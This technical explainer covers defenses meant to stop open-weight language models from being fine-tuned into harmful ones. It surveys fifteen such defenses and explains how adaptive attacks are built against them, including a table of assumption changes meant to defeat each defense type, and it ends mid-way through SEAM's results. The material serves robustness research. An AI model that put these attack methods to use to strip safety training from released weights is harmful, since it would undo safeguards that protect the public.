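# Defense-aware attacks on harmful fine-tuning defenses

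## What harmful fine-tuning defenses try to prevent

A harmful fine-tuning defense is a change a developer makes to a language model before release so that anyone who later trains it on harmful data either fails to make it harmful or ends up with a broken model. In a defense-aware attack, or adaptive attack, the tester knows how the defense works and designs the training to exploit that knowledge. In a fixed attack, the tester chooses a training procedure in advance and applies it unchanged to every defense. *One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveyed fifteen defenses, ten of them from 2025 or later, and found that researchers had tested them largely against fixed attacks.

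### Open weights and retraining

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Its weights, usually several billion numbers, determine those probabilities. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that users who run such a model privately can delete its input and output filters, and that the developer can neither monitor use centrally nor withdraw the release. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the earlier version. It can't do the same for its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. A safeguard therefore has to be built into the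 weights themselves to survive release.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model, usually on a small and specialized data set. The trainer chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on that data. For language models this is ordinarily the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

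$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, so a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16 (the narrow dimension of $B$ and $A$), LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People with modest hardware can therefore retrain fairly large models.

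Developers also use fine-tuning to make models safe. In refusal training, they train the model to decline harmful requests. In unlearning, they train it to do badly on a chosen body of knowledge, such as expert knowledge of biological weapons, while keeping its other abilities. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, cite evidence that current safety methods suppress or bypass harmful capabilities without removing them. To measure how quickly those capabilities return, they fine-tuned an undefended Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion weights on harmful questions and answers from a public research data set. At the lowest of their three learning rates, the model's average score from a harmfulness classifier rose from 0.05 to 0.47 with 1,000 examples and to 0.74 with 10,000.

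Fine-tuning can make a model harmful without making it worse at anything else. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2 model on a sentiment-classification task and mixed in varying shares of harmful data. Harmfulness rose with the share of harmful data, while accuracy on the task hardly changed.

### The threat model

A threat model states who acts when, and with what powers. In this one the defender acts once. Starting from base weights $\theta$, the developer trains toward some defensive objective and publishes the result, the defended model $\theta_{\text{def}}$. From then on the attacker chooses everything: the training data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates), which parameters to train, and how long to continue. Zloczower and colleagues write the outcome as

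$$\theta_{\text{atk}} = \mathcal{A}(\theta_{\text{def}};\, \mathcal{D}_{\text{atk}}, \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}, \eta, T)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training algorithm, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{atk}}$ the attacker's data, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ the loss the attacker minimizes and $T$ the number of steps.

These are broad powers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by access, and several of its types have much less. Some can only slip bad examples into someone else's dataset, and others can only publish a tampered LoRA adapter and wait for people to download it. An attacker with released weights can read and change all of them.

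Releasing a model's weights rules out many defenses. Methods that constrain the fine-tuning run or repair the model afterward require a provider who controls the run. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, points out that open weights leave only the defenses a developer builds in before release. A fine-tuning service, where customers upload data and a company does the training, lets the provider also control the algorithm, its settings and the data, as *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes. The subject here is released weights, where those controls do not exist.

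The attacker has limited compute. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assume that no attacker will use a significant fraction of the compute it took to train the model, because somebody with that much compute could train an unprotected model from scratch. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit.

What a defense can achieve depends on the attacker's training budget. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) separates strong resistance, where no amount of training pushes the model past a harmfulness threshold, from weak resistance, where doing so takes more steps than the attacker can afford. Casper and colleagues regard only weak resistance as realistic, since enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. They report that ordinary safety training and unlearning have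 withstood at most dozens of steps. For defenses built to resist tampering, the original papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. These figures are not directly comparable, because one step usually processes several examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

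The defender also works under constraints. Overwriting the weights with noise would make a model very resistant but useless, as Tamirisa and colleagues remark. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* lists three conditions besides resistance. Stability requires the defended model to perform about as well on harmless tasks as the original. Generalization requires the defense to hold against harmful data that the defender never saw. Trainability requires that users can still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes in about the usual number of steps. The paper treats trainability as optional, since a model that resists all training also resists harmful training. But if honest users can't fine-tune the model, they have a reason to remove the defense.

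### When an attack counts as a success

Harmful loss, $\mathcal{L}_h$, is the model's average prediction error on harmful prompt-response pairs. The lower it is, the better the model fits harmful answers. Capability loss, $\mathcal{L}_c$, is the average prediction error on ordinary tasks, and a lower value means a more useful model. Zloczower and colleagues count an attack as successful only if

$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_{\text{atk}}) \le \tau_h \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{L}_c(\theta_{\text{atk}}) \le \tau_c$$

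where $\tau_h$ and $\tau_c$ are thresholds for acceptable performance on data kept out of training. This is the joint success condition. Suppose that $\tau_h = 1.0$ and $\tau_c = 2.0$. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Harmful loss | Capability loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended model as released | 3.5 | 1.6 | Safe and useful |
| After attack A | 3.1 | 1.7 | Attack failed: the model barely fits harmful answers |
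| After attack B | 0.7 | 6.0 | Attack failed: harmful but incoherent |
| After attack C | 0.8 | 1.8 | Attack succeeded |

Attack B reaches the lowest harmful loss and would rank first on harm alone. But a capability loss of 6.0 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of $e^{-6}$, about one in 400, compared with one in five for the released model. Such a model may reproduce the look of a harmful answer, but it can hardly follow an instruction or keep a series of facts consistent, so the attacker has gained little beyond the training examples.

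Hossain and colleagues searched for the settings of a full fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, that would maximize only a harmfulness score. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. Their main comparisons therefore include only attacks that reduce the model's accuracy by at most a tenth of its original value. Like most evaluators, they report scores instead of losses, using a judge model to grade answers to harmful prompts and standard tests to measure capability. The theory uses losses because training acts on them.

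Earlier definitions did not require the attacked model to remain capable. Rosati and colleagues call an attack successful once the model passes a harmfulness threshold, and Tamirisa and colleagues also define the attacker's goal by a safety metric alone. Requiring capability keeps evaluators from mistaking ruined models for dangerous ones. It also lets a defender succeed by ruining the model, so it matters whether the requirement is fair. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may not need preserved capability, and someone who wants abusive messages can use a less capable model than someone who wants technical help. Results also depend on how much capability loss the definition allows. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% loss of accuracy instead of 10%, harmfulness after the attack rose again, most visibly for two small Qwen models.

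### Anchoring and self-destruction

A defender can target either of the condition's two clauses. An anchoring defense targets the first by trying to keep harmful training from making progress. Zloczower and colleagues give three alternative ways to do this, any one of which is enough. Let $g$ be the gradient of the harmful loss at the released weights $\theta_{\text{def}}$, and let $\theta^*$ be the attacker's goal, a set of weights that is both harmful and capable. In the first alternative, $g \approx 0$, so the harmful loss is nearly flat around the released weights and gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. In the second, the inner product $\langle g,\, \theta^* - \theta_{\text{def}} \rangle$ is zero or positive, so there is a slope, but stepping down it brings the model no closer to $\theta^*$. In the third, the harmful loss is still above $\tau_h$ after the attacker takes $k$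 steps. Twelve of the fifteen surveyed defenses are anchoring defenses.

One line of work tried to slow harmful training by giving the harmful loss a large condition number, which means the loss surface bends far more sharply in some directions than in others. Gradient descent tends to make slow progress on such a surface. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) found that this is not sufficient, because the harmful loss can still drop fast if the gradient at the released weights is large. The method it proposes, BECON, therefore also tries to place the released model on a plateau, where the gradient is small.

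A self-destruction defense targets the second clause. It lets the harmful loss fall but makes the model's general capability degrade with it, so the attack ends with $\mathcal{L}_h$ below $\tau_h$, as the attacker wanted, but $\mathcal{L}_c$ far above $\tau_c$ (row B of the table above). Three of the fifteen defenses, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, work this way. They need to preserve trainability, because if harmless fine-tuning also triggered the collapse, it would ruin ordinary users' models.

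### Four loss templates

The two strategies describe what the defender wants to happen to the attacker, and the defender pursues them by training the model on a loss. Zloczower and colleagues found that the fifteen defenses use variants of only four losses. Each variant builds on an ordinary alignment loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$, in which $\mathcal{L}_s$ rewards refusal of harmful prompts and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the capability loss, without which the model would be safe but unusable.

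Robustness to bounded perturbations has the form

$$\lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

This objective finds the disturbance $\delta$ within a permitted set that damages alignment most, and adjusts the weights until alignment holds even under that disturbance. The first term, with weight $\lambda$, protects capability. Vaccine is the clearest example. Huang and colleagues had noticed that harmful fine-tuning shifts the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors that represent a text as it passes through the layers. Even the embeddings of the original safety-training data moved, and they moved further when the share of harmful data was larger. Vaccine therefore applies the disturbance to the embeddings rather than the weights, so $\theta + \delta$ is shorthand in its case.

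Each training step of Vaccine takes two passes. The first computes the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to the embedding $e_l$ at every layer $l$ and scales the whole to a fixed length $\rho$:

$$\epsilon_l^* = \rho\, \frac{\nabla_{e_l} \mathcal{L}}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|}$$

To a first approximation, this is the most damaging disturbance of that length. The second pass adds it to the embeddings and updates the weights to reduce the resulting loss. As *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) explains, a larger $\rho$ requires the model to stay safe under a bigger shift but makes the alignment objective harder to meet. A variant, T-Vaccine, disturbs only selected layers, and *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) gives the memory needed to disturb all of them as a reason.

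Removal of harmful information has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h) - \beta \mathcal{L}_h(\theta)$$

Because the harmful loss has a minus sign, minimizing the whole expression pushes that loss up, with strength $\beta$. The term $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalizes useful structure in the model's internal activations on a set of harmful texts, $\mathcal{D}_h$. This term is included because a model can lose the ability to output harmful text while its inner layers still hold most of what it would need to recover that ability. For instance, RepNoise pushes those activations toward random noise, and KT-IPA maps them onto random target vectors. Both templates so far are used for anchoring.

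Look-ahead simulation has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h)$$

During its own training the defender runs a small imitation of the attack, arrives at weights $\theta'$, and penalizes whatever it does not want to find there. Booster simulates a single harmful step of fixed length $a$ and penalizes the resulting drop in harmful loss. For a short step that drop is approximately

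$$\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h\!\left(\theta - a\, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta)}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\|}\right) \approx a\, \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\|$$

so Booster in effect penalizes the size of the harmful gradient, which is the first of the three anchoring alternatives. Other look-ahead defenses, TAR among them, simulate a run of several steps. CTRAP turns the same template to self-destruction. It too simulates one harmful step, but it then trains the model so that the weights after the step yield a fixed error token in general conversation. Which strategy a look-ahead defense serves thus depends entirely on $R$.

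Coupling of harmful to benign training has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + C(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h, \mathcal{D}_c)$$

where $C$ is the coupling term and $\mathcal{D}_c$ a sample of ordinary tasks. There is no simulated attack. The added term ties improvement on harmful data to deterioration on ordinary data, and a line of calculus shows how that can work. A small step down the harmful loss, $-\eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_h$, changes the capability loss by about $-\eta \langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_c, \nabla \mathcal{L}_h \rangle$. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the inner product is negative and the capability loss goes up. SEAM trains for that opposition directly. SDD gets at it through the data: its designers fine-tune the model on harmful prompts paired with fluent, high-quality answers to something else entirely. A later attacker has to overturn that pairing,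 and the designers intend the effort to damage the model's ability to follow instructions in general. Coupling always serves self-destruction.

The full survey looks like this.

| Defense | Strategy | Template | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Anchoring | Perturbation | Alignment holds when the embeddings shift |
| T-Vaccine | Anchoring | Perturbation | The same, with disturbances in selected layers only |
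| VAA | Anchoring | Perturbation | Extra protection for the safety examples that a trial attack erases first |
| SAM-unlearning | Anchoring | Perturbation | The unlearned model sits in a flat region that resists relearning |
| LoX | Anchoring | Perturbation, by analogy | Amplified alignment changes move the weights to flatter ground, with no further training |
| AntiDote | Anchoring | Perturbation or look-ahead | Safety survives LoRA patches that a second network generates |
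| RepNoise | Anchoring | Removal | Harmful activations resemble noise |
| KT-IPA | Anchoring | Removal and look-ahead | Harmful activations land on random targets, and alignment holds under simulated attacks |
| Booster | Anchoring | Look-ahead | One harmful step gains little |
| Antibody | Anchoring | Perturbation and look-ahead | The model still refuses after one harmful step |
| MLAC | Anchoring | Look-ahead | Harmful loss stays high through a simulated run |
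| TAR | Anchoring | Look-ahead | The safeguard holds through a simulated run |
| CTRAP | Self-destruction | Look-ahead | Harmful steps lead to a model that emits an error token |
| SEAM | Self-destruction | Coupling | Lowering harmful loss raises capability loss |
| SDD | Self-destruction | Coupling | Harmful training damages instruction-following |

Not every defense fits exactly one template. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote under look-ahead simulation in one place and bounded perturbations in another. Both are reasonable, since a generated LoRA patch simulates an attack and perturbs the weights. LoX optimizes none of the four losses. Developers also combine templates deliberately. VaccineBooster, the method in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combines Vaccine's perturbed embeddings with Booster's simulated harmful step.

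The fifteen defenses also don't cover the whole field. Hossain and colleagues tested six pre-release defenses that the survey leaves out (ReFAT, Representation Routing, LAT, CRL, CTRL and RSN-Tune), and BECON came later. The four templates describe the defenses that one group of researchers examined, and a new defense may rest on an assumption that none of the templates captures.

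## How an attack is derived from a defense's assumptions

The method for building a defense-aware attack comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. To make one, the attacker usually computes the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error changes with each pixel. The attacker then moves the pixels a little in the direction that raises the error, pulls the image back if it has strayed too far from the original, and repeats. A defense that makes the gradient useless can therefore look strong because this search fails, even though adversarial examples still exist.

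*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found obfuscated gradients in seven of nine defenses from a single machine learning conference. Some defenses contained a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness that made each gradient unreliable, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers worked around these obstacles, defeating six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly.

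Thermometer encoding, a defense for image classifiers, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the encoding unchanged and the gradient disappears. Its designers wrote a special attack for the encoding, trained the classifier on the resulting images, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, but kept it when running the classifier. Accuracy fell to 30%, while a classifier trained on adversarial examples without the encoding kept about 50%. The designers had trained against a weak attack, and their classifier did poorly against a stronger one. Look-ahead defenses run the same risk because they also train against an attack that the defender wrote.

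Athalye and colleagues add that the tester should build an adaptive attack only after the designers have completely specified the defense, and that only the threat model should limit the attack. If the designers then change the defense, the tester needs a new attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen published defenses without new techniques, although almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the design of adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

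### From a claim to an attack objective

Tramèr and colleagues first read a defense's paper and code to find the component the defense depends on. They then write a loss that is low only when an image gets past that component, minimize it, and revise it if the attack fails. One example is their attack on *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 method for detecting adversarial images.

The designers claimed that random noise disturbs adversarial images more than ordinary ones, so a detector can add noise to an image and check whether the classifier's scores shift. They reported catching 71.4% of adversarial images. Let $z(x)_j$ be the classifier's score for class $j$ on image $x$, and let $y$ be the class with the highest score on the clean image. For every other class $i$, write $m_i(x) = z(x)_y - z(x)_i$ for the lead of $y$ over $i$. The detector averages over random noise $\delta$ and computes a statistic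 that Tramèr and colleagues split into two terms:

$$s_1 + s_2, \qquad \text{where} \quad s_1 = -\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[m_i(x+\delta)\right] \quad \text{and} \quad s_2 = m_i(x)$$

The detector rejects the image if this sum exceeds a threshold for any $i$. The term $s_2$ is the lead of the chosen class over class $i$ on the clean image. The term $s_1$ is the lead of class $i$ over the chosen class once noise is added, so it is negative if the chosen class stays ahead. Noise barely changes these leads for an ordinary image, so the two terms nearly cancel. The example below uses made-up scores and a made-up threshold of 3 to show why the existing attacks failed.

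| Image | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | −9 | 10 | 1 |
| Attack that maximizes the classifier's confidence | −25 | 40 | 15 |
| Attack that makes the smallest possible change | 6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |

The confident image has an abnormally large $s_2$. The minimally changed image has a large $s_1$ because it lies so close to the border between two classes that noise pushes it back across. The designers had also tried an attack that averages over the noise. This lowers $s_1$, but the classifier remains far too confident, so the detector still catches most of these images.

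The detector thus depended on attackers producing images that were either too confident or too close to the border. Tramèr and colleagues wrote an objective that avoids both. They picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and altered $x$ into an $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

If an image's scores match those of an ordinary image, its $s_2$ is ordinary too. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images in one configuration and 10% in another. The designers had averaged the wrong objective over the noise. Averaging the score-matching objective instead also makes $s_1$ ordinary, and the detector then caught none of the images.

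Another of the thirteen defenses accepts an image only if its predicted label stays the same when noise is added and the image lies close to a decision boundary. Its designers assumed that no adversarial image could meet both conditions. Tramèr and colleagues took a confidently misclassified image and moved it back toward the original until it passed both checks. Self-destruction defenses similarly assume that an attacker can't make the model harmful while keeping it capable.

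### From images to weights

A fine-tuning attack is also a search by gradient descent, but it changes weights instead of pixels. In the image work, the attacker must usually stay within a small fixed distance of the original image but may compute for as long as necessary. Athalye and colleagues, for example, regard a cap of a few thousand iterations as meaningless. An attacker who holds a model's weights can change them by any amount and is limited only by data, compute and expertise. A cap on training makes sense here because the threat model assumes limited compute, but it should reflect how much compute an attacker could obtain, which may be far more than the defense's designers used in their tests.

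The method then has four steps. Booster, the defense that penalizes the gain from one simulated harmful step, serves as the example.

1. State what the defense claims, including the amount of training it should withstand and how capability is to be measured. Booster's claim is that harmful fine-tuning makes little progress.
2. Find what the claim assumes about the attacker. Booster's designers assume that the one simulated step is a good guide to the many steps of a real attack.
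3. Change that assumption and nothing else. The tester keeps the data, the learning rate and the choice of trained parameters, and lets the attack continue for longer.
4. Run the changed attack on the undefended model as well. If it fails there, the attack is too weak to say anything about Booster. If it succeeds equally on both models, Booster adds nothing against it.

Interpreting an attack result often depends on comparing it with the result for an undefended model. Tramèr and colleagues needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool one defended image classifier, about the same as the published figure of 15 for an undefended classifier. For a speech recognizer with a detector, the median distortion was 46 units, compared with 41 without the detector.

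The same comparison is useful when a tester drops the assumption that the attacker fine-tunes the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested an attack that uses no gradient training. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any of its 96 variants drew a harmful answer. It succeeded on 85% of one benchmark's prompts against an undefended Llama model, 73% against the same model with SEAM and 26% with TAR.

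Testers can also check the attack itself. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for the image field, recommends verifying that the adaptive attack outperforms all others. If a standard attack does more damage, the tester has built the adaptive one badly. The paper also recommends increasing the permitted image distortion until attacks always succeed. For attacks that change a model's weights, the equivalent is to train for longer. Enough fine-tuning should eventually undo any safeguard, so if an attack stalls however long it runs, the problem may be a flaw in the attack rather than a strong defense.

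*A Few Steps Further*, the October 2026 revision of Zloczower and colleagues' survey, argues that all four loss templates rest on a limited model of the attacker, so each template suggests a test.

| Template | What the designers assume about the attack | Change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation (Vaccine) | It shifts the embeddings or weights no further than the disturbances used in defense training | Continue training until the shift is larger |
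| Removal (RepNoise) | It starts from the scrambled activations and finds nothing useful elsewhere in the model | Disturb or reset the scrambled layers before harmful training |
| Look-ahead (Booster, TAR) | It resembles the simulated attack in length, data and order | Train for longer, or train on harmless data first |
| Coupling (SEAM, SDD) | It trains on harmful data alone, so nothing opposes the loss of capability | Add ordinary tasks to the attacker's objective |

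The table gives a starting point for each defense, but some defenses need more than one row. For example, the last two changes both apply to CTRAP, because it simulates a harmful step, as Booster does, but aims to make the model self-destruct. A tester who changes one assumption at a time can see which one fails, but a real attacker has no reason to change only one, and the strongest attack may combine several changes. Against *The Odds are Odd*, an attack that only matched the scores left up to 17% of the images detectable. Averaging over noise as well made the rest undetectable.

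### The locality argument

A more general reason to expect such attacks to work is that a defender can shape the loss at only a small fraction of the possible weight settings. Let $N$ be the settings where the defender has shaped the loss, which may be a neighborhood of the released weights $\theta_{\text{def}}$ or the points along a simulated attack. Let $S$ be the settings that meet the joint success condition, where the model is both harmful and capable. The defense may make progress toward $S$ slow or impossible inside $N$, but the attacker needs only one route from $\theta_{\text{def}}$ to $S$ that it has the resources to follow, and that route may run outside $N$.

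When $N$ is a simulated path through a space with billions of dimensions, a real attack can leave it at the first step. When $N$ is a ball of radius $r$ around the released weights and no training step is longer than $s$, the attacker needs at least $r/s$ steps to get out. A wider ball therefore delays the attacker longer, but it guarantees nothing about weights outside it. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that there is no way around a defense, while an attacker has to find only one.

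One of the thirteen image defenses makes local gradients misleading. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the classifier and sets the rest to zero, so the loss forms small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. A gradient describes only the plateau on which the attacker computes it. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which revealed the broader slope. For the stronger of two classifiers, accuracy under attack fell from the reported 50% to 0.16%. Booster can similarly make the harmful gradient small at the released weights without making it small further away.

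Local defenses don't always fail. Adversarial training of image classifiers is local because it trains the classifier on the worst disturbances within a fixed distance of each training image. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for its best-known version, which kept 47% accuracy under attack. But the attacker in that threat model must stay within the same distance that the defender trained on, and they note that the protection is limited when distance is measured differently. When weights are released, the threat model doesn't limit how far an attacker can move them.

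The locality argument therefore shows only that a defense has not ruled out an escape. The loss at parameters the defender never examined determines whether an escape route exists within a realistic budget and whether gradient descent would find it with little compute. The properties trained near $\theta_{\text{def}}$ might extend far from it, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### Testing locality with longer attacks

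The cleanest test so far changes only the length of training. Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned models, each protected by one of six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD), on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes. They tested each defense on four open-weight models at three learning rates, for 72 defended runs, and attacked the undefended versions in the same way. A judge model scored answers to 1,000 unseen harmful prompts from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request.

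Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs, by 0.372 on average. That count slightly overstates the result because it includes increases as small as 0.022. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models, including Booster's, finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Some attacks also damaged the model. With VAA on Qwen3, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while average accuracy on four ordinary tests fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker would have gained little from that model.

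VAA on Zephyr, another open-weight model, was the exception. Its harmfulness did not exceed 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model's accuracy was only 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, so the defense had already made the model much less useful. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the defense would withstand a longer attack.

These results show that resistance usually doesn't last, but they are weaker evidence that locality is the reason. If a defense worked well inside a sizable protected region, harmfulness should stay low for a while and rise once training leaves that region. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as for the undefended model. So the protected regions may have been tiny, or the defenses may have done little even inside them. The experiment tracked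 harmfulness and capability but reported no measure of how far the weights moved. It also used one random seed per run and included no removal defense.

A defender can respond by simulating a longer attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a look-ahead defense that runs many steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the total change in the weights, $\delta$. It then trains the model to give safe answers both with and without $\delta$ added. Because a long simulation takes a lot of compute, PATCHER reuses each $\delta$ for several updates before computing a new one.

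The paper's theory describes what the extra steps buy. Suppose that the defender simulates $k$ steps and the real attack takes $T$ steps, at least as many. Let $\sigma$ be the relative error in the gradient the defender trains on, compared with the gradient that would best prepare the model for the real attack. For a small learning rate $\eta$, approximately,

$$\sigma \lesssim \eta M_- T + \eta M_+ G\,(T - k)$$

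The constants $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the harmful and safe losses can change, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term, which disappears when the simulation is as long as the real attack, but the first term remains and grows with the length of the real attack. If $M_-$ and $M_+ G$ are equal, simulating all 1,000 steps of a 1,000-step attack only halves the bound compared with simulating almost none. The result assumes that the attacker uses the defender's harmful data and learning rate and stays in a region where both losses are smooth. It limits an error in the defender's training and doesn't establish a minimum effort for the attacker.

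In experiments, PATCHER did better than this theory can guarantee. The researchers attacked a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights by full fine-tuning on three harmful data sets, and tested each attack on three sets of prompts. After training on the first data set, the attack succeeded on 18% to 27% of prompts against PATCHER, and on 39% to 59% against a reference model with only ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Vaccine and TAR were no better than the reference model in any of the nine comparisons. A longer simulated path can therefore protect against some attacks that don't follow it exactly, but how much it helps depends on the attacker's data. After training on the third data set, the attack succeeded on 71% of the prompts in one test set against PATCHER, compared with 76% against the reference model.

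## Adding a second objective to harmful training

Besides training for longer, an attacker facing a self-destruction defense such as SEAM or CTRAP can change the loss by adding ordinary tasks to the training objective. Whether this defeats the defense depends on how tightly the defense links harmful training to a decline in general capability. SEAM makes this link most explicit.

### How SEAM ties harm to capability

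Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, train SEAM on a sum of three losses. For the first, they take 4,000 harmful prompt-response pairs and 4,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and compute the gradient of the model's prediction error on samples from each set. Call the harmful gradient $g_h$ and the ordinary one $g_c$. The loss is the cosine of the angle between them:

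$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{\langle g_h, g_c \rangle}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_c\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training pushes it toward −1, so that each step that lowers the harmful loss also reduces capability. The size of that reduction also depends on the length of $g_c$. A model that does well on ordinary tasks is usually near a low point of the capability loss, where $g_c$ is short, so the attacker's first few steps may reduce capability only slightly.

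The second loss makes the attack longer. Wang and colleagues observe that a short attack might end before it has ruined the model, so they add an unlearning term that trains the model to fit harmful answers worse. This term is the negative of the harmful loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}} = -\mathcal{L}_h$. The attacker then starts further from the goal and needs more steps, each of which damages the model. Increasing a loss without limit can ruin a model's other abilities, so they pass this term through a logarithm to weaken its effect.

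The third loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}$, is the prediction error on the same harmful prompts paired with refusals, which Wang and colleagues collected from GPT-4o. It gives the model something definite to say in place of the answers it is unlearning. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{up}}(\theta) + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{sd}}(\theta)$$

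with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$ in their experiments.

The cosine term is hard to train on. It is already built from gradients, so its own gradient involves second derivatives, which form a matrix (the Hessian) with one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that would be about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The calculation needs only the product of this matrix with certain vectors, however, and Wang and colleagues estimate each product from two ordinary gradients taken a small distance $\epsilon$ apart:

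$$H v \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon v) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

The resulting error is provably at most roughly proportional to $\epsilon$. In practice, a very small $\epsilon$ causes rounding problems, and both very small and large values either damaged the released model or weakened the self-destruction. The proof covers only how accurately the defender trains, so it doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve.

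Wang and colleagues tested the defense by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, at five learning rates. The table gives averages over 20 runs, in percent. Harmfulness is a classifier's score, and accuracy is the average on four general tests. Before the attack, the SEAM model's accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 51.6% for the undefended model.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: accuracy | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: accuracy |
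|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Second | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| Third | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| Fourth | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| Highest | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

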